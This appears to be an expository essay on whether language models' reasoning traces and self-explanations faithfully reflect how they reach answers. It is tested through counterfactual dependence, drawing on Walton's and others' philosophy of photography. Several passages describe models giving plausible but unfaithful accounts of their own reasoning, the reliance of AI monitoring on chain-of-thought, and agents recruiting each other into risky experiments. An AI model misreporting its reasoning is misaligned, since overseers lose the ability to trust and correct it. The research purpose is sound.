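# Counterfactual dependence as a test of faithful model explanations and reasoning traces

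## Reasoning traces, self-explanations and what it means for them to be faithful

One thing depends counterfactually on another if changing the second would have changed the first. A photograph depends in this way on the scene in front of the camera, which is partly why people accept photographs as evidence. A similar question is whether a language model's explanation is evidence of how it reached its answer. Many models write out apparent reasoning before they answer, and most will explain an answer on request. Researchers call such text faithful when it correctly represents what produced the answer. Reading the text is a poor way to judge whether it is faithful, because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing can produce a good explanation of almost anything, including an answer it reached some other way.

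### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picked "all", the most likely next token is now "the". Writing a page takes hundreds of these steps.

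A language model also answers questions by predicting likely continuations of text. If a prompt contains the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" followed by "A:", then "Charles" should be a likely continuation. Once "Charles" is added to the text, "Darwin" should be next.

The model computes each token by passing numbers through many layers of the network, and none of this computation appears in the text. The text so far, whether the user or the model wrote it, is input to the computation of each new token, so what the model has already written can change what it writes next.

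A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 cm. In a typical trace, the model first writes that a perimeter is the sum of all three sides and that one side is missing. It then applies Pythagoras's theorem (25 + 144 = 169), takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30 before giving its answer. Because the 13 is already in the text, the model can use it and does not have to get from 5 and 12 to 30 in one step. Developers have built heavily on this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes "reasoning systems" that use extra computing power on intermediate steps, with the clearest gains in mathematics,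 coding and science.

However, the model's answer does not have to come from the trace. The question stays in the text the model reads, so the model may compute the answer directly from it, or recall the answer from training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prominent published training recipes mainly reward outcomes. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, scored its output for a correct answer and a correct format, and did not directly assess the content of the trace. This kind of training reinforces whatever text tends to lead to correct answers, whether or not that text accurately records how the model found them.

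The text a user sees under a heading such as "thinking" may not be the raw reasoning trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation shown in the interface. A summary can omit the raw trace's hesitations and corrections, or make the trace seem more coherent than it was. Even a perfect summary would have any flaws that the trace has. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and gpt-5.5 reasoning models expose only summaries.

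### Explaining before the answer and explaining after it

A self-explanation is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. The model may write it before or after the answer, and the order matters because models generate text in one direction. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares both kinds in models that answer questions about a passage. Its prompt for the after-the-fact kind asks for two fields, the answer and then one to three sentences of explanation. The model has already written the answer when it starts the explanation, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce it. The explanation may still be true, but it can only be a report or a reconstruction. An explanation that comes before the answer could be part of the process it describes.

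A request for an explanation, unlike the explanation itself, is in the prompt from the start, so it can change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for calling self-explanations "questionably faithful".

A reasoning trace becomes a self-explanation only when a reader takes it as an account of why the model gave its answer. The triangle trace contains the steps of a calculation, like a pupil's working on scrap paper, and nobody asked the model for its reasons. Readers readily treat it as an account of why the model answered "30 cm" because it looks like one.

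### Plausible, accurate, faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader. It is accurate if its statements about the world are true and its reasoning is correct. It is faithful if it represents what produced the answer. People confuse these properties because a competent, honest human expert's explanations usually have all three. Plausibility depends on the audience. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a lay reader but not a doctor. Accuracy can be checked against the subject under discussion, but checking faithfulness requires evidence about the model, which expertise in medicine or arithmetic doesn't provide.

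An invented example shows how all three differ. Suppose a small model answers "yes" when asked whether 97 is a prime number, and internally it used only the crude rule that numbers ending in 7 are prime. It might give any of three explanations.

- "97 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and any number below 100 that passes those tests is prime." Many readers would accept this. It is wrong, since 49, 77 and 91 pass the same tests, and the model performed no such tests. The explanation is plausible and nothing else.
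- "97 divides 96! + 1." This is true, and by a theorem of number theory it does prove that 97 is prime. Most readers would find it baffling, and the model did nothing of the kind. The explanation is accurate only.
- "97 ends in 7, and numbers ending in 7 are prime." Anyone who thinks of 27 will reject this. Yet it is exactly how the model got its answer, so it is faithful while being neither plausible nor accurate.

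An explanation that is plausible and accurate but unfaithful is especially hard to detect, because readers find it convincing and fact-checkers find no errors in it. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to add 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the description leaves out part of what the model did.

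It is also easy to find explanations that are plausible but inaccurate. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", separately and sometimes got a coherent-looking argument for "yes" both times. Each argument may seem sound when read alone, but they cannot both be right.

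The answer and the trace in a single response can also differ in accuracy. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step, and on the hardest problems 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. They are careful not to call these traces unfaithful. Checking the steps does not show whether an invalid trace accurately records a flawed process that reached the right answer by luck, or is text that played no part in a sound process.

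For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation has to identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate to one another. It doesn't have to include every calculation. In the case of 97, "it ends in 7" would be enough, although the network performed many numerical operations to apply that rule.

### Counterfactuals and interventions

Saying that something produced an answer usually implies a counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different. For example, if a working thermometer reads 20 °C in a room at 20 °C, it would have read 15 °C had the room been at 15 °C. A thermometer with its needle jammed at 20 °C gives the same correct reading in the same room, so the dial alone doesn't show which one works. But the jammed thermometer's reading is worthless as evidence about the room, because it would have been 20 °C at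 any temperature.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what else changes. If a thermometer is held against a bag of ice, its needle falls if it is working and stays still if it is jammed. Interventions are better evidence than observation alone, because two things can change together without affecting each other. Two working thermometers in the same kitchen rise and fall together all year, but warming one in your hand does not move the other. Interventions also show the direction of an effect, since pushing the needle up to 30 does not warm the kitchen. But an intervention can mislead if it breaks the system. A thermometer thrown into a fire will break, and its behaviour as it breaks is no guide to how it worked on the wall.

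Counterfactual tests are easy to run on language models, because an experimenter can edit a text and run the same model on it again. Barez and colleagues describe a simple intervention, which is to replace a step in the reasoning trace with its logical negation and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the step appears not to have affected it. But the model samples tokens at random, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. The experimenter therefore needs to run both the original and the edited version several times. Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise say that faithfulness tests should not treat the output of a single run as definitive.

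### Why people rely on traces

Whether a trace is faithful matters little when a model is solving a puzzle about triangles. It matters more in late 2026 because language models now work as agents: they run code, use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the trace is often the most readable record of what they were doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as common for one language model to monitor another by reviewing its actions, its trace or both, to block harmful actions before they take effect. OpenAI treats the ability to monitor its models as a central part of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) acknowledges that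 this ability has so far relied partly on traces. This reliance makes practical sense because *Monitoring Monitorability*, a conference paper on how to measure this ability, found that monitoring traces works better than monitoring actions alone. Taylor and colleagues and OpenAI both warn that the conditions that make traces useful are weakening or likely to weaken.

Monitoring can work even if traces are somewhat unfaithful. If an agent's trace contains a plan to delete the logs, the monitor should raise an alarm whether or not those sentences caused what the agent did next. Li and colleagues therefore argue that evidence that a monitor works is not evidence that the trace is faithful, and vice versa.

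Faithfulness matters more in auditing and debugging, where the question is why something happened. After an incident, investigators read traces to reconstruct what the agents were doing. Puduppully and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that used the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents to report how they coordinated and recruited one another into risky experiments. When engineers debug a bad decision, a faithful trace is more useful than a sensible-sounding one, because an unfaithful trace can lead them to look for the fault in the wrong place. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while the trace contains the words "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the trace would look for a fault in detection rather than in classification.

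The habit is also widespread in research. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and estimated that 21.7% of them based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace accurately describes the model's computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

All these readers have a finished text and want to know about a process they did not see. People looking at pictures have long been in a similar position. Imagine a photograph and a very realistic painting of the same street, each with a red car at the kerb, so alike that nobody can tell them apart at arm's length. An insurer who needs to know whether the car was there will normally accept the photograph as evidence, but not the painting. The same question applies to a reasoning trace, which might resemble either the photograph or the painting.

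## How a photograph depends on what it shows

Accuracy alone doesn't explain why an insurer would prefer a photograph to a painting, because people fake photographs and a careful painter can get every detail of a street right. Kendall Walton's *Transparent Pictures* (1984) attributes the difference to how each picture comes to match its subject. A photograph depends on the street directly, while a painting depends on it only through what the painter thinks is there. Walton concluded from this that people literally see their dead relatives when they look at photographs of them. That conclusion has not convinced many philosophers, but most of its critics accept the point about dependence, which is all that a test of model explanations needs.

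### Walton's argument

Walton calls photographs transparent because, in his view, we see things through them, much as we see distant things through a telescope. He does not mean that the photograph is invisible, or that looking at one feels like meeting the person. Cohen and Meskin, in *Photographs Are Not Transparent*, reject the view but set out its basis clearly. They list three features that photographs share with ordinary sight:

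1. The picture depends counterfactually on its subject. If your ancestor had smiled instead of frowning, her photograph would have looked different.
2. This dependence does not run through the beliefs or other mental states of whoever made the picture.
3. Viewers' likely confusions follow real similarities. The things that people mix up in photographs are mostly things that look alike.

These features support Walton's claim that photographs are transparent, meaning that we see things through them. He holds that part of seeing something is having visual experiences that it causes "in a purely mechanical manner". The ancestor caused her photograph mechanically, and the photograph causes a visual experience in whoever looks at it now, so the viewer sees the ancestor. She had to affect a painter's mind before she could affect a painted portrait, so nobody sees her through the painting.

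Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, points out that photographs might have one of the features that seeing requires and lack another, just as a shape can have four sides without being a square. Walton's argument therefore works best as a challenge. Almost everyone agrees that we see things through mirrors and telescopes, so anyone who denies that we see things through photographs should be able to identify the relevant difference.

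### Holding beliefs fixed

A careful painting also depends on its subject. If the red car at the kerb had been blue, a painter working from life would have painted a blue car, but only after noticing its colour. The two kinds of picture differ when the car changes and the maker's beliefs stay fixed. If the car were blue but the painter still believed it was red, perhaps because of the evening light, the painting would show a red car. A photographer with the same false belief would still get a picture of a blue one.

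A photograph depends on what it shows regardless of what the photographer believes. The philosopher Gregory Currie calls this natural dependence, usually contrasted with intentional dependence, which passes through somebody's mental states. Yetter-Chappell (2017), in *Seeing through eyes, mirrors, shadows and pictures*, quotes Walton's short version of the contrast: "The painter paints what he thinks he sees," while the photographer gets whatever is in front of the camera.

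In one of Walton's cases, an explorer comes back from a jungle with pictures of a living dinosaur. If they are sketches, we have to rely on what the explorer believed. The explorer drew a dinosaur, so presumably believed that one was there, and perhaps had good grounds for believing it. Learning that the explorer had a high fever that week would ruin the evidence. If the pictures are photographs, the fever hardly matters. The explorer could even insist that the animal was a big lizard, and we could look at the photographs and disagree. We still have to assume that they are photographs, that the dinosaur is not a model, and that there was, in Walton's phrase, "no monkey business" in the processing.

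*Arrangement and Timing* (Cavedon-Taylor, 2021) repeats an example from Currie in which a painter and a photographer are both hallucinating. The painter paints the hallucination, but the photographer's picture shows what is really there.

Cavedon-Taylor also uses the real case of Leland Stanford, who wanted to know whether a galloping horse ever has all its hooves off the ground at once. He took the question to the photographer Eadweard Muybridge instead of to a painter. A painting would have shown what the painter believed about galloping horses, or thought they had seen, and Stanford wanted to find out whether such beliefs were accurate. Belief-independence also explains why photographs can surprise the people who take them. A stranger or a dog can spoil a holiday snap without the photographer noticing until later, which we call "photobombing", a word with no equivalent for paintings.

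People can learn something new from a drawing. Costello (2017), in *What's So New about the “New” Theory of Photography?*, reports an example from the philosopher Dominic Lopes. Galileo carefully copied the patterns of light and dark he saw on the moon through his telescope, and by doing so he learnt that the moon was pitted, not smooth. He had drawn the evidence before he held the belief. Lopes argues that much drawing works this way, including doodles, rubbings and tracings. If independence from its maker's beliefs made a picture a photograph, he says, many of these would be photographs.

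That is a good objection to a definition of photography, but it only slightly weakens the distinction between the two kinds of dependence, which doesn't have to match the one between cameras and pencils. A rubbing of a gravestone is good evidence of the inscription for the same reason that a photograph is.

Automatic doodles also show why dependence and belief-independence are separate requirements. Someone on a long phone call might absent-mindedly copy the outline of the desk lamp, and the drawing may depend on the lamp without depending on any belief about it. Someone else might always draw spirals, whatever is on the desk. Beliefs about the desk don't guide that drawing either, but it is no better as evidence about the desk than the jammed thermometer is about the temperature. A drawing made without the guidance of its maker's beliefs is evidence about its subject only if it also depends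 on that subject.

Yetter-Chappell attacks the belief condition from the other side, with an invented painter called Harold who has a perfect visual memory and cannot imagine things differently from how they were. His paintings look exactly like photographs. He chooses a shade of blue because he believes that it matches the sea, and he is always right. A photograph of the Obamas on election night would have been different if the scene had been different, and so would Harold's painting of them. Yetter-Chappell asks why it should matter that one of the two mechanisms includes beliefs.

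If Harold really is incapable of error or invention, his painting of the street is as good as a photograph for the insurer. But ordinary painters tire, fill in what they did not notice, and sometimes lie. Errors often enter through beliefs, which seems to be the main reason the belief condition is useful as a rule about evidence. Harold's case also shows that the condition must specify whose beliefs are held fixed. If journalists sent Harold to paint an event, his painting would depend on the event whatever the journalists believed, but not if we also held Harold's beliefs fixed. Walton's later wording covers this because it holds fixed the mental states of the photographer "and anyone else".

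### A machine that prints descriptions

Walton imagined a machine that detects incoming light and prints a description of the scene in words. When pointed at a house, it prints "house". It would have printed "barn" if a barn had been there, so the description depends on the scene. This dependence is also belief-independent, because it doesn't go through the beliefs of a painter or witness. Yet Walton thought it obvious that a person reading the printout does not see the house. If he was right, seeing requires more than dependence and belief-independence.

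Walton suggests that people who make a mistake about a photograph are likely to take a thing for something that looks like it, whereas one misread letter in a text can lead them to something quite different. Magnus says this suggestion has gone mostly undiscussed. Someone who looks at a house in fog, or at a blurred photograph of one, may take it for a barn or a woodshed, because those look like houses. Someone who reads a smudged printout may take "house" for "horse" or "hearse", and "cat" for "cot", because the words look alike even though the things they name do not.

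The relevant difference between a camera and a description machine is the kind of mistake each makes, not how often. A good description machine could be right far more often than a cheap camera. Its printout can also be useful evidence, even if Walton is right that we don't see things through it. If a machine of proven quality had printed "red car at kerb, 14:05", the insurer would have good reason to accept it, although nobody would say that the insurer had seen the car.

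A language model's reasoning trace is also text, so it can never meet the similarity condition in the way that a photograph does. It doesn't need to, because whether something is evidence depends mainly on the first two conditions. The third condition is still useful because it shows how text goes wrong. A small change in wording can make a large change in meaning, so a trace that is missing only a "not" is far from accurate.

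### Pictures made from words

Machines can now turn pictures into descriptions and descriptions into pictures. Magnus asked Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts, for a historically accurate portrait of Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat. The first result was a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head. Magnus asked whether this image meets Walton's conditions.

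It does better than one might expect. Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln's face did not shape the image, because Magnus typed a prompt and the program did the rest. The programmers' beliefs about algorithms and data did have an effect, but their beliefs about Lincoln played no more part than Magnus's did. (A user who generates many images, picks the best and revises the prompt is another matter, because that user's beliefs guide the result.)

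The image also seems to depend on Lincoln. If he had lost his nose as a boy, photographs of him would have shown it. The program's training data includes such photographs, so the nose in the generated portrait would probably have looked different. This dependence is indirect, but Magnus notes that such dependence survives copying. In the 1890s *McClure's Magazine* printed a halftone reproduction of a photograph of a daguerreotype (an early kind of photograph) of the young Lincoln, and each copy depended on the one before it.

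The generated portrait therefore belongs with photographs rather than paintings if we judge by dependence and belief-independence. Magnus thinks this can't be right, and finds the decisive difference in Walton's similarity condition. When the prompt named "Ehbruham Lynkon", the program produced a man who did not look much like Lincoln. A request for an orange colour scheme can produce fruit. Such mistakes don't happen with a camera, because nobody has to spell a person's name correctly to photograph them. Because generated images are open to verbal as well as visual confusions, Magnus concludes that they are less transparent than photographs.

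| | Depends on its subject | Independent of the maker's beliefs about the subject | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Yes | Yes | Things that look alike |
| Painting from life | Yes, if the painter is careful | No | Things that look alike |
| Description printed by a machine | Yes | Yes | Words that look alike |
| Generated portrait | Loosely, through photographs in the training data | Yes | Both kinds |

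The nose example supports only a limited kind of dependence. The portrait depends on what Lincoln generally looked like, but not on how he looked on any particular day, and the pom-pom doesn't depend on anything he ever wore. Because a picture can depend on its apparent subject in some respects and not in others, asking whether the whole picture is counterfactually dependent isn't useful.

Magnus leaves text generators aside, but a similar point applies to them. If a model writes that Lincoln was tall, it probably would have written something else had he been short, because its training data would have been different. We can't infer from this dependence on the world whether the model's account of its own reasoning depends on that reasoning. In the triangle trace, the number 13 might depend on geometry and still have played no part in how the model got to 30.

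### Do we literally see through photographs?

Edwin Martin thought that Walton's argument fell short. Footprints and seismograph readings are as mechanical as photographs, and so are photographs so badly exposed or focused that they show no recognisable image. Yet we obviously don't see a foot through a footprint or an earthquake through a wavy line. Walton (1986), in *Looking Again through Photographs*, replied that some of Martin's examples would count against seeing through photographs only if they also counted against the possibility of perception. He thought the others rested on a misunderstanding of his claim, since mechanical causation was only one of several restrictions on which causes we see. Everyone agrees that some causes of a visual experience are not things we see. When you read by lamplight, for example, the power station is one of the causes of your experience, but you don't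 see it.

The similarity condition helps exclude the seismograph, because a small earthquake and a quarry blast can leave similar lines on the paper but look nothing alike to someone standing nearby. The ruined photograph may not even meet the dependence condition. If a film is so overexposed that it would have come out white whatever was in front of the camera, the picture does not depend on the scene in the relevant way, although light from the scene caused it. The footprint is harder to exclude. It depends on the sole of the boot, regardless of anyone's beliefs, and boots that a tracker confuses usually have similar soles. A defender of transparency has to add another condition or accept that we can see a boot's sole in the mud. Footprints and seismograph readings are still good evidence, in large part because they depend on their causes.

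Currie and Noël Carroll answered Walton's challenge more directly by proposing that seeing something requires some grasp of where it is relative to you. When you see a cup in the ordinary way, you can tell roughly where it is, but you can't tell from a photograph of Lincoln where he is. This requirement would explain why we can see things through telescopes but not through photographs.

Walton answered with two stories about a carnation, which Cohen and Meskin retell. In the first, a viewer sees the flower through a long series of mirrors without knowing how many there are or how they are angled. In the second, the carnation is right in front of the viewer, who suspects that there are mirrors nearby and so does not know where it is. Walton thinks that both viewers see the carnation, and concludes that seeing a thing does not require knowing where it is. Currie was willing to say that the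 viewer in the first story does not see it.

Cohen and Meskin agree with Walton that seeing an object does not require any knowledge or belief about it. If you suddenly stopped believing that there was a flower in front of you, you would still see the flower. They instead require the visual process to be a reliable source of information about where the object is relative to the viewer, whether or not the viewer believes that information. Eyes, periscopes and mirrors meet this requirement, but photographs do not, even if they reveal much else.

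This is an improvement, but whether a process counts as reliable depends on how one describes it, and Cohen and Meskin admit that they cannot solve that general problem. When a viewer looks through twenty mirrors at unknown angles, the process is a reliable guide to where things are if it is described as "looking in a mirror", but not if the description includes the number of mirrors and their unknown angles.

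Yetter-Chappell also describes a stranger case, in which you have artificial eyes that send signals wirelessly to your brain, and you take them off at night. A friend steals them and leaves them on his kitchen table. When you wake up, you see a kitchen but have no idea where it is relative to your body. Someone could object that you still know where things are relative to your eyes. Yetter-Chappell replies that something similar is true of a photograph. In the wider argument, Yetter-Chappell moves by small steps from eyes to mirrors, then to a phone used as a mirror, a phone with a delay, a film, and a single frame of that film, and asks at which step seeing stops.

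The dispute continues in *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021), where Vivian Mizrahi argues that photographs are literally transparent and have all the essential properties of transparent materials. Magnus thinks the disagreement is mainly about the word "seeing", which seems right for most of it. Currie, Carroll, Cohen and Meskin can all deny that anyone sees Lincoln in a photograph and still accept that the photograph would have been different if he had worn a different coat.

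### Where the photographer comes in

Other critics object that theories like Walton's leave out the photographer. These theories say that objects cause their own photographs, but photographers choose the lens, the angle and the moment, and people admire photographs as things that somebody made. Cavedon-Taylor calls this the Problem of the Missing Agent.

Cavedon-Taylor's solution borrows a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A terrorist wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car, and days later the general turns the key and dies in the explosion. Turning the key is the triggering cause, which explains why something happened at that moment. The bomb is the structuring cause, which explains why turning the key set off an explosion instead of starting the engine. Neither would have been enough without the other, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause.

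Pressing the shutter is the triggering cause of a photograph, and the scene in front of the camera is the structuring cause. When someone photographs a cathedral, pressing the shutter explains why there is a photograph at all, and the cathedral explains why the photograph shows a cathedral. In painting, the painter's actions explain both why the picture exists and what it shows.

The photographer can also change the scene itself, for example by arranging the folds of a sitter's dress. The arrangement then depends on the photographer's beliefs and wishes, but the photograph still depends on the arrangement. If the dress slips just before the shutter opens, the picture shows it slipped, whatever the photographer thinks. A staged photograph can therefore be accurate about what was in front of the camera but very misleading about other things.

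The solution works for the moment of exposure but explains less about what happens afterwards, which is what much of the "new theory" of photography is about. Costello traces this theory to writers including Patrick Maynard, Dawn Wilson and Lopes. Wilson points out that making a photograph takes several stages. Light forms an image inside the camera, the film or sensor records information from that image, and a further process turns the information into a visible picture. What the new theorists call the orthodox view instead treats the photograph as existing as soon as light hits the film. The same digital data could even be turned into sound. People can intervene at every stage after the recording, and photographers have always done so, by lightening part of a print or combining several negatives. Lopes defines a photograph as a picture that comes from a process that includes such a recording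 and further steps for producing an image, and his definition doesn't require belief-independence.

Costello asks whether someone could alter a photograph of the Eiffel Tower until it looked like the Taj Mahal and still call it a photograph of the Eiffel Tower. If the new theory allows that, it has trouble explaining why anyone trusts photographs. Lopes answers that trust comes from the practices that surround particular uses of photography. News agencies, police forces and laboratories have rules about what people may do to an image. In 1989 the Associated Press adopted a policy against altering the content of news photographs, and in 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* fired the photographer Brian Walski for merging two pictures taken moments apart in Iraq.

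Lopes points out that the camera alone doesn't guarantee dependence, since every later step can preserve or destroy it. Walton's talk of mechanical causes can obscure this. Intervention isn't always harmful, however. Astronomers often assign arbitrary colours to different gases, which makes an image less like what an eye would see but more informative. The colours are false but still vary with the gas. Walski's merged picture looked more natural but was worse evidence, because the composition that readers saw did not depend on any single moment in front of the camera.

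### The modest claim

Most parties accept that, if nobody has interfered in the wrong way with the process that produced a photograph, many of its features would have been different had the scene been different, even if everyone's beliefs about the scene had stayed the same. This claim is narrower than transparency or any definition of photography. According to Costello, almost all of Walton's critics accept his account of this natural counterfactual dependence, even those who find it odd to say that we see our ancestors through photographs. Lopes refuses to make such dependence a condition for being a photograph, but he might well agree that most photographs have it, and the rules he describes for newspapers and laboratories exist largely to protect it.

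Someone can accept this claim without believing that people see things through photographs or denying that photographers make choices. It also applies beyond light and pictures, to gravestone rubbings, seismograph readings, and the words Walton's machine produces.

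## What makes a picture good evidence

A picture can depend on its subject and still be poor evidence. Suppose the painter of the street with the red car is honest and careful enough for the painting to depend on the car. The insurer still has reason to hesitate, because he can't tell from the painting whether the painter was careful, a moment's inattention would have produced a different picture of the same street, and the painting may be exact about the car but vague about everything behind it. Philosophers writing after Walton tried to say what else good evidence needs, and they mostly looked at ways of making pictures rather than at individual pictures.

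### Carrying information

Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, start with a notion of information from Dretske. One thing carries information about another when there is an objective probabilistic link between them, whatever anyone believes about it. In their example, a room is much more likely to be at 72°F when a working thermometer in it reads 72°F than when it reads something else.

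Now suppose that a second room happens to be at 72°F too. The reading matches that temperature equally well but carries no information about it, because the match is a coincidence. If the second room cooled down, the reading would stay the same. (If air flowed between the rooms and kept their temperatures in step, the thermometer would carry information about both.)

In this account, counterfactuals are only evidence of the probabilistic link. Cohen and Meskin later proposed to define information by the counterfactual itself, partly because it is hard to say what objective probability means for an event that happens only once. They say that x's having feature F carries the information that y has G exactly when x would not have had F if y had not had G. For example, the red patch in a photograph carries the information that the car was red if a car of another colour would not have left that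 patch. *Counterfactuals vs. conditional probabilities* (2008) argues that the new definition has no real advantage. The two definitions should nearly always agree for ordinary photographs.

Cohen and Meskin also distinguish a type of picture, such as photography, from its instances, such as the photograph of the street. A type carries a given kind of information if its instances typically do, even if some don't. Photography therefore carries information about streets, although a photograph taken with the lens cap on carries none. Conversely, one painted portrait may carry a great deal of information about its sitter although painted portraits as a type do not, because painters flatter, invent and forget.

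They call photographs "spatially agnostic informants" because photographs carry information about how things look but not about where those things are relative to the viewer. They denied that we see through photographs because of this limitation, but here it helps explain why photographs are useful. A mirror shows you a carnation only if you, the mirror and the flower are suitably lined up, and then the reflection also carries information about where the flower is. You can look at a photograph of the carnation anywhere. Black-and-white photographs are similarly uninformative about colour, but nobody values them for that, since we can rarely see something without seeing its colours.

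### Knowing which pictures to trust

An accurate portrait also carries information about how someone looked and none about where they are, yet people do not treat portraits as evidence the way they treat photographs. According to Cohen and Meskin, this is because viewers judge a picture by the type they recognise it as. Most people can recognise a photograph, and they believe that photographs carry information about how things looked. Someone who looks at an accurate portrait usually recognises only that it is a portrait, and knows that portraits can be inaccurate. "Accurate portrait" is also a type, but its instances are hard to recognise just by looking.

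Illustrations of birds are better evidence because birdwatchers recognise the style and setting and believe such pictures are informative. Mistaking one type of picture for another also affects trust. Someone who thinks a photograph is a painting will give it less weight, even though the picture is the same.

In *Photography and Its Epistemic Values*, a reply to Cavedon-Taylor, Cohen and Meskin compare this with choosing a witness. You want to learn about a dog called Fido, and you may ask one person one question. Some people know the truth and are obviously honest. Some are obvious charlatans. The rest are a mixture of good and bad reporters whom you can't tell apart. A good reporter from the last group would give you the information you want, but you would have no reason to believe it, so you would do better to ask someone who is obviously honest.

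This explains how much weight people give to pictures, but not whether that weight is justified. Cohen and Meskin accept that a doctored photograph can get more trust than it deserves. To judge whether people are right to trust a type of picture, we also need some measure of how good it is as evidence.

### Reliability and richness

Abell, in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, proposes two measures, the reliability of the process that produces a picture and the richness of the picture itself. Photographs can convince us that something existed, as those of the now extinct Tasmanian tiger do, and this requires a reliable process. They can also reveal details that people easily overlook, which is why detectives study them and eBay buyers search them for flaws. This second use requires a rich picture as well as a reliable process.

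A process is reliable only if its pictures are likely to carry information in a form that viewers can use. A colour negative of a red car carries information about the car's colour, because a blue car would have left a different colour on the film. But the negative does not depict the car as red. Someone who knows how the film works could infer the red, but Abell points out that a lawyer would still give a jury prints, even if the jurors knew that negatives carry the same information. This is a problem for Cohen and Meskin, because negatives are also an easily recognised type. Abell therefore requires information "in depictive form", which means that the picture must carry the information that an object has a property and must also depict the object as having it.

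The obvious definition of reliability would be the probability that a picture's subject was as the picture shows it. Abell avoids this because of doubts about whether such probabilities can be objective. She uses possible worlds instead, following the philosopher David Lewis. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, and worlds that differ less from ours are nearer to it. Her definition works as follows:

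1. Take any picture that the process did not actually produce but might have.
2. Find the world nearest to ours in which that picture exists and its subject was as depicted when someone made the picture.
3. From that world, find the closest one in which the picture exists but its subject was not as depicted.
4. The greater the distance between those two worlds, the more reliable the process. (Abell assumes that our world is nearer to the first of them.)

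For example, suppose a green van is parked at a kerb and someone photographs it. A white van could have produced the same photograph only with something like a coloured filter or a retouched print. A painting of the green van may also be accurate, but the painter could easily have produced the same picture from a white van by misremembering the colour or preferring green.

A picture's richness is the number of features it carries information about in depictive form. Abell explains how to count these features using a portrait of a woman. If the portrait would have shown one of her hairs differently had that hair been shaped differently, the shape of that hair counts as a feature. If only her being bald would have changed how the portrait shows her hair, then only her having hair counts, even if the painter put in hundreds of convincing strands.

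Even a sharp photograph can be uninformative in some respects. In *The New Theory of Photography* (Abell, Atencia-Linares and colleagues, 2018), Abell repeats Costello's example of Lee Friedlander's series *Stems*, which shows flower stems in vases with only a narrow range of distances in focus. An extra stem at the back of a vase would not have changed the picture unless Friedlander had noticed it and adjusted the focus.

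A picture's reliability and richness can both vary with the kind of feature. Black-and-white film gives reliable, rich information about shapes but poor information about colours. Abell gives no formula for combining the two, because people need them in different proportions. Stanford needed a reliable answer to one question about a horse's hooves. A detective needs both reliability and richness, while a fashion stylist looking at catwalk pictures for ideas can accept some errors in return for plenty of detail.

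### Court drawings and stock mountains

Court drawings are another counterexample to Cohen and Meskin's explanation. Viewers recognise them easily and generally believe they carry information about how people in court looked. Even so, Abell argues that most newspapers and news programmes would use photographs if courts allowed them. She thinks people rightly regard photographs as more reliable and richer than drawings.

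Professional norms and the fear of losing work make court drawing more reliable than most other drawing. But an artist might still intend to mislead, or lack the skill to draw a likeness. The artist must also make marks one at a time while the people in court move, which limits how many features the drawing can record. Most cameras record every part of a scene at once. Abell notes that many of the paintings that rival photographs in richness are still lifes or copies of photographs.

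A picture drawn from a stock formula can be worse evidence. An artist in front of a mountain might draw it with careful attention, or might use a standard way of drawing mountains, such as a pointed triangle with snow on top. The formulaic drawing need not depend on the mountain's shape. It may still match the mountain, but only as the thermometer's reading matched the temperature of the second room. It might carry a little information, since the artist would perhaps have chosen another formula for a lake, but it carries almost none about this particular mountain, however many crags and shadows the formula includes. The amount of detail in a picture is therefore a poor guide to its richness, and the same may be true of the explanations that models write.

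We can't identify good evidence just by asking whether a picture depends on its maker's beliefs. Like Lopes, Abell thinks careful drawing often doesn't depend on them. She cites experiments on a visual illusion in which people misjudge the sizes of discs but open their finger and thumb to the right width when they reach for one, so the information that guides a hand can differ from what a person consciously sees. But absent-minded doodles may not depend on the maker's beliefs either, and they rarely make good evidence.

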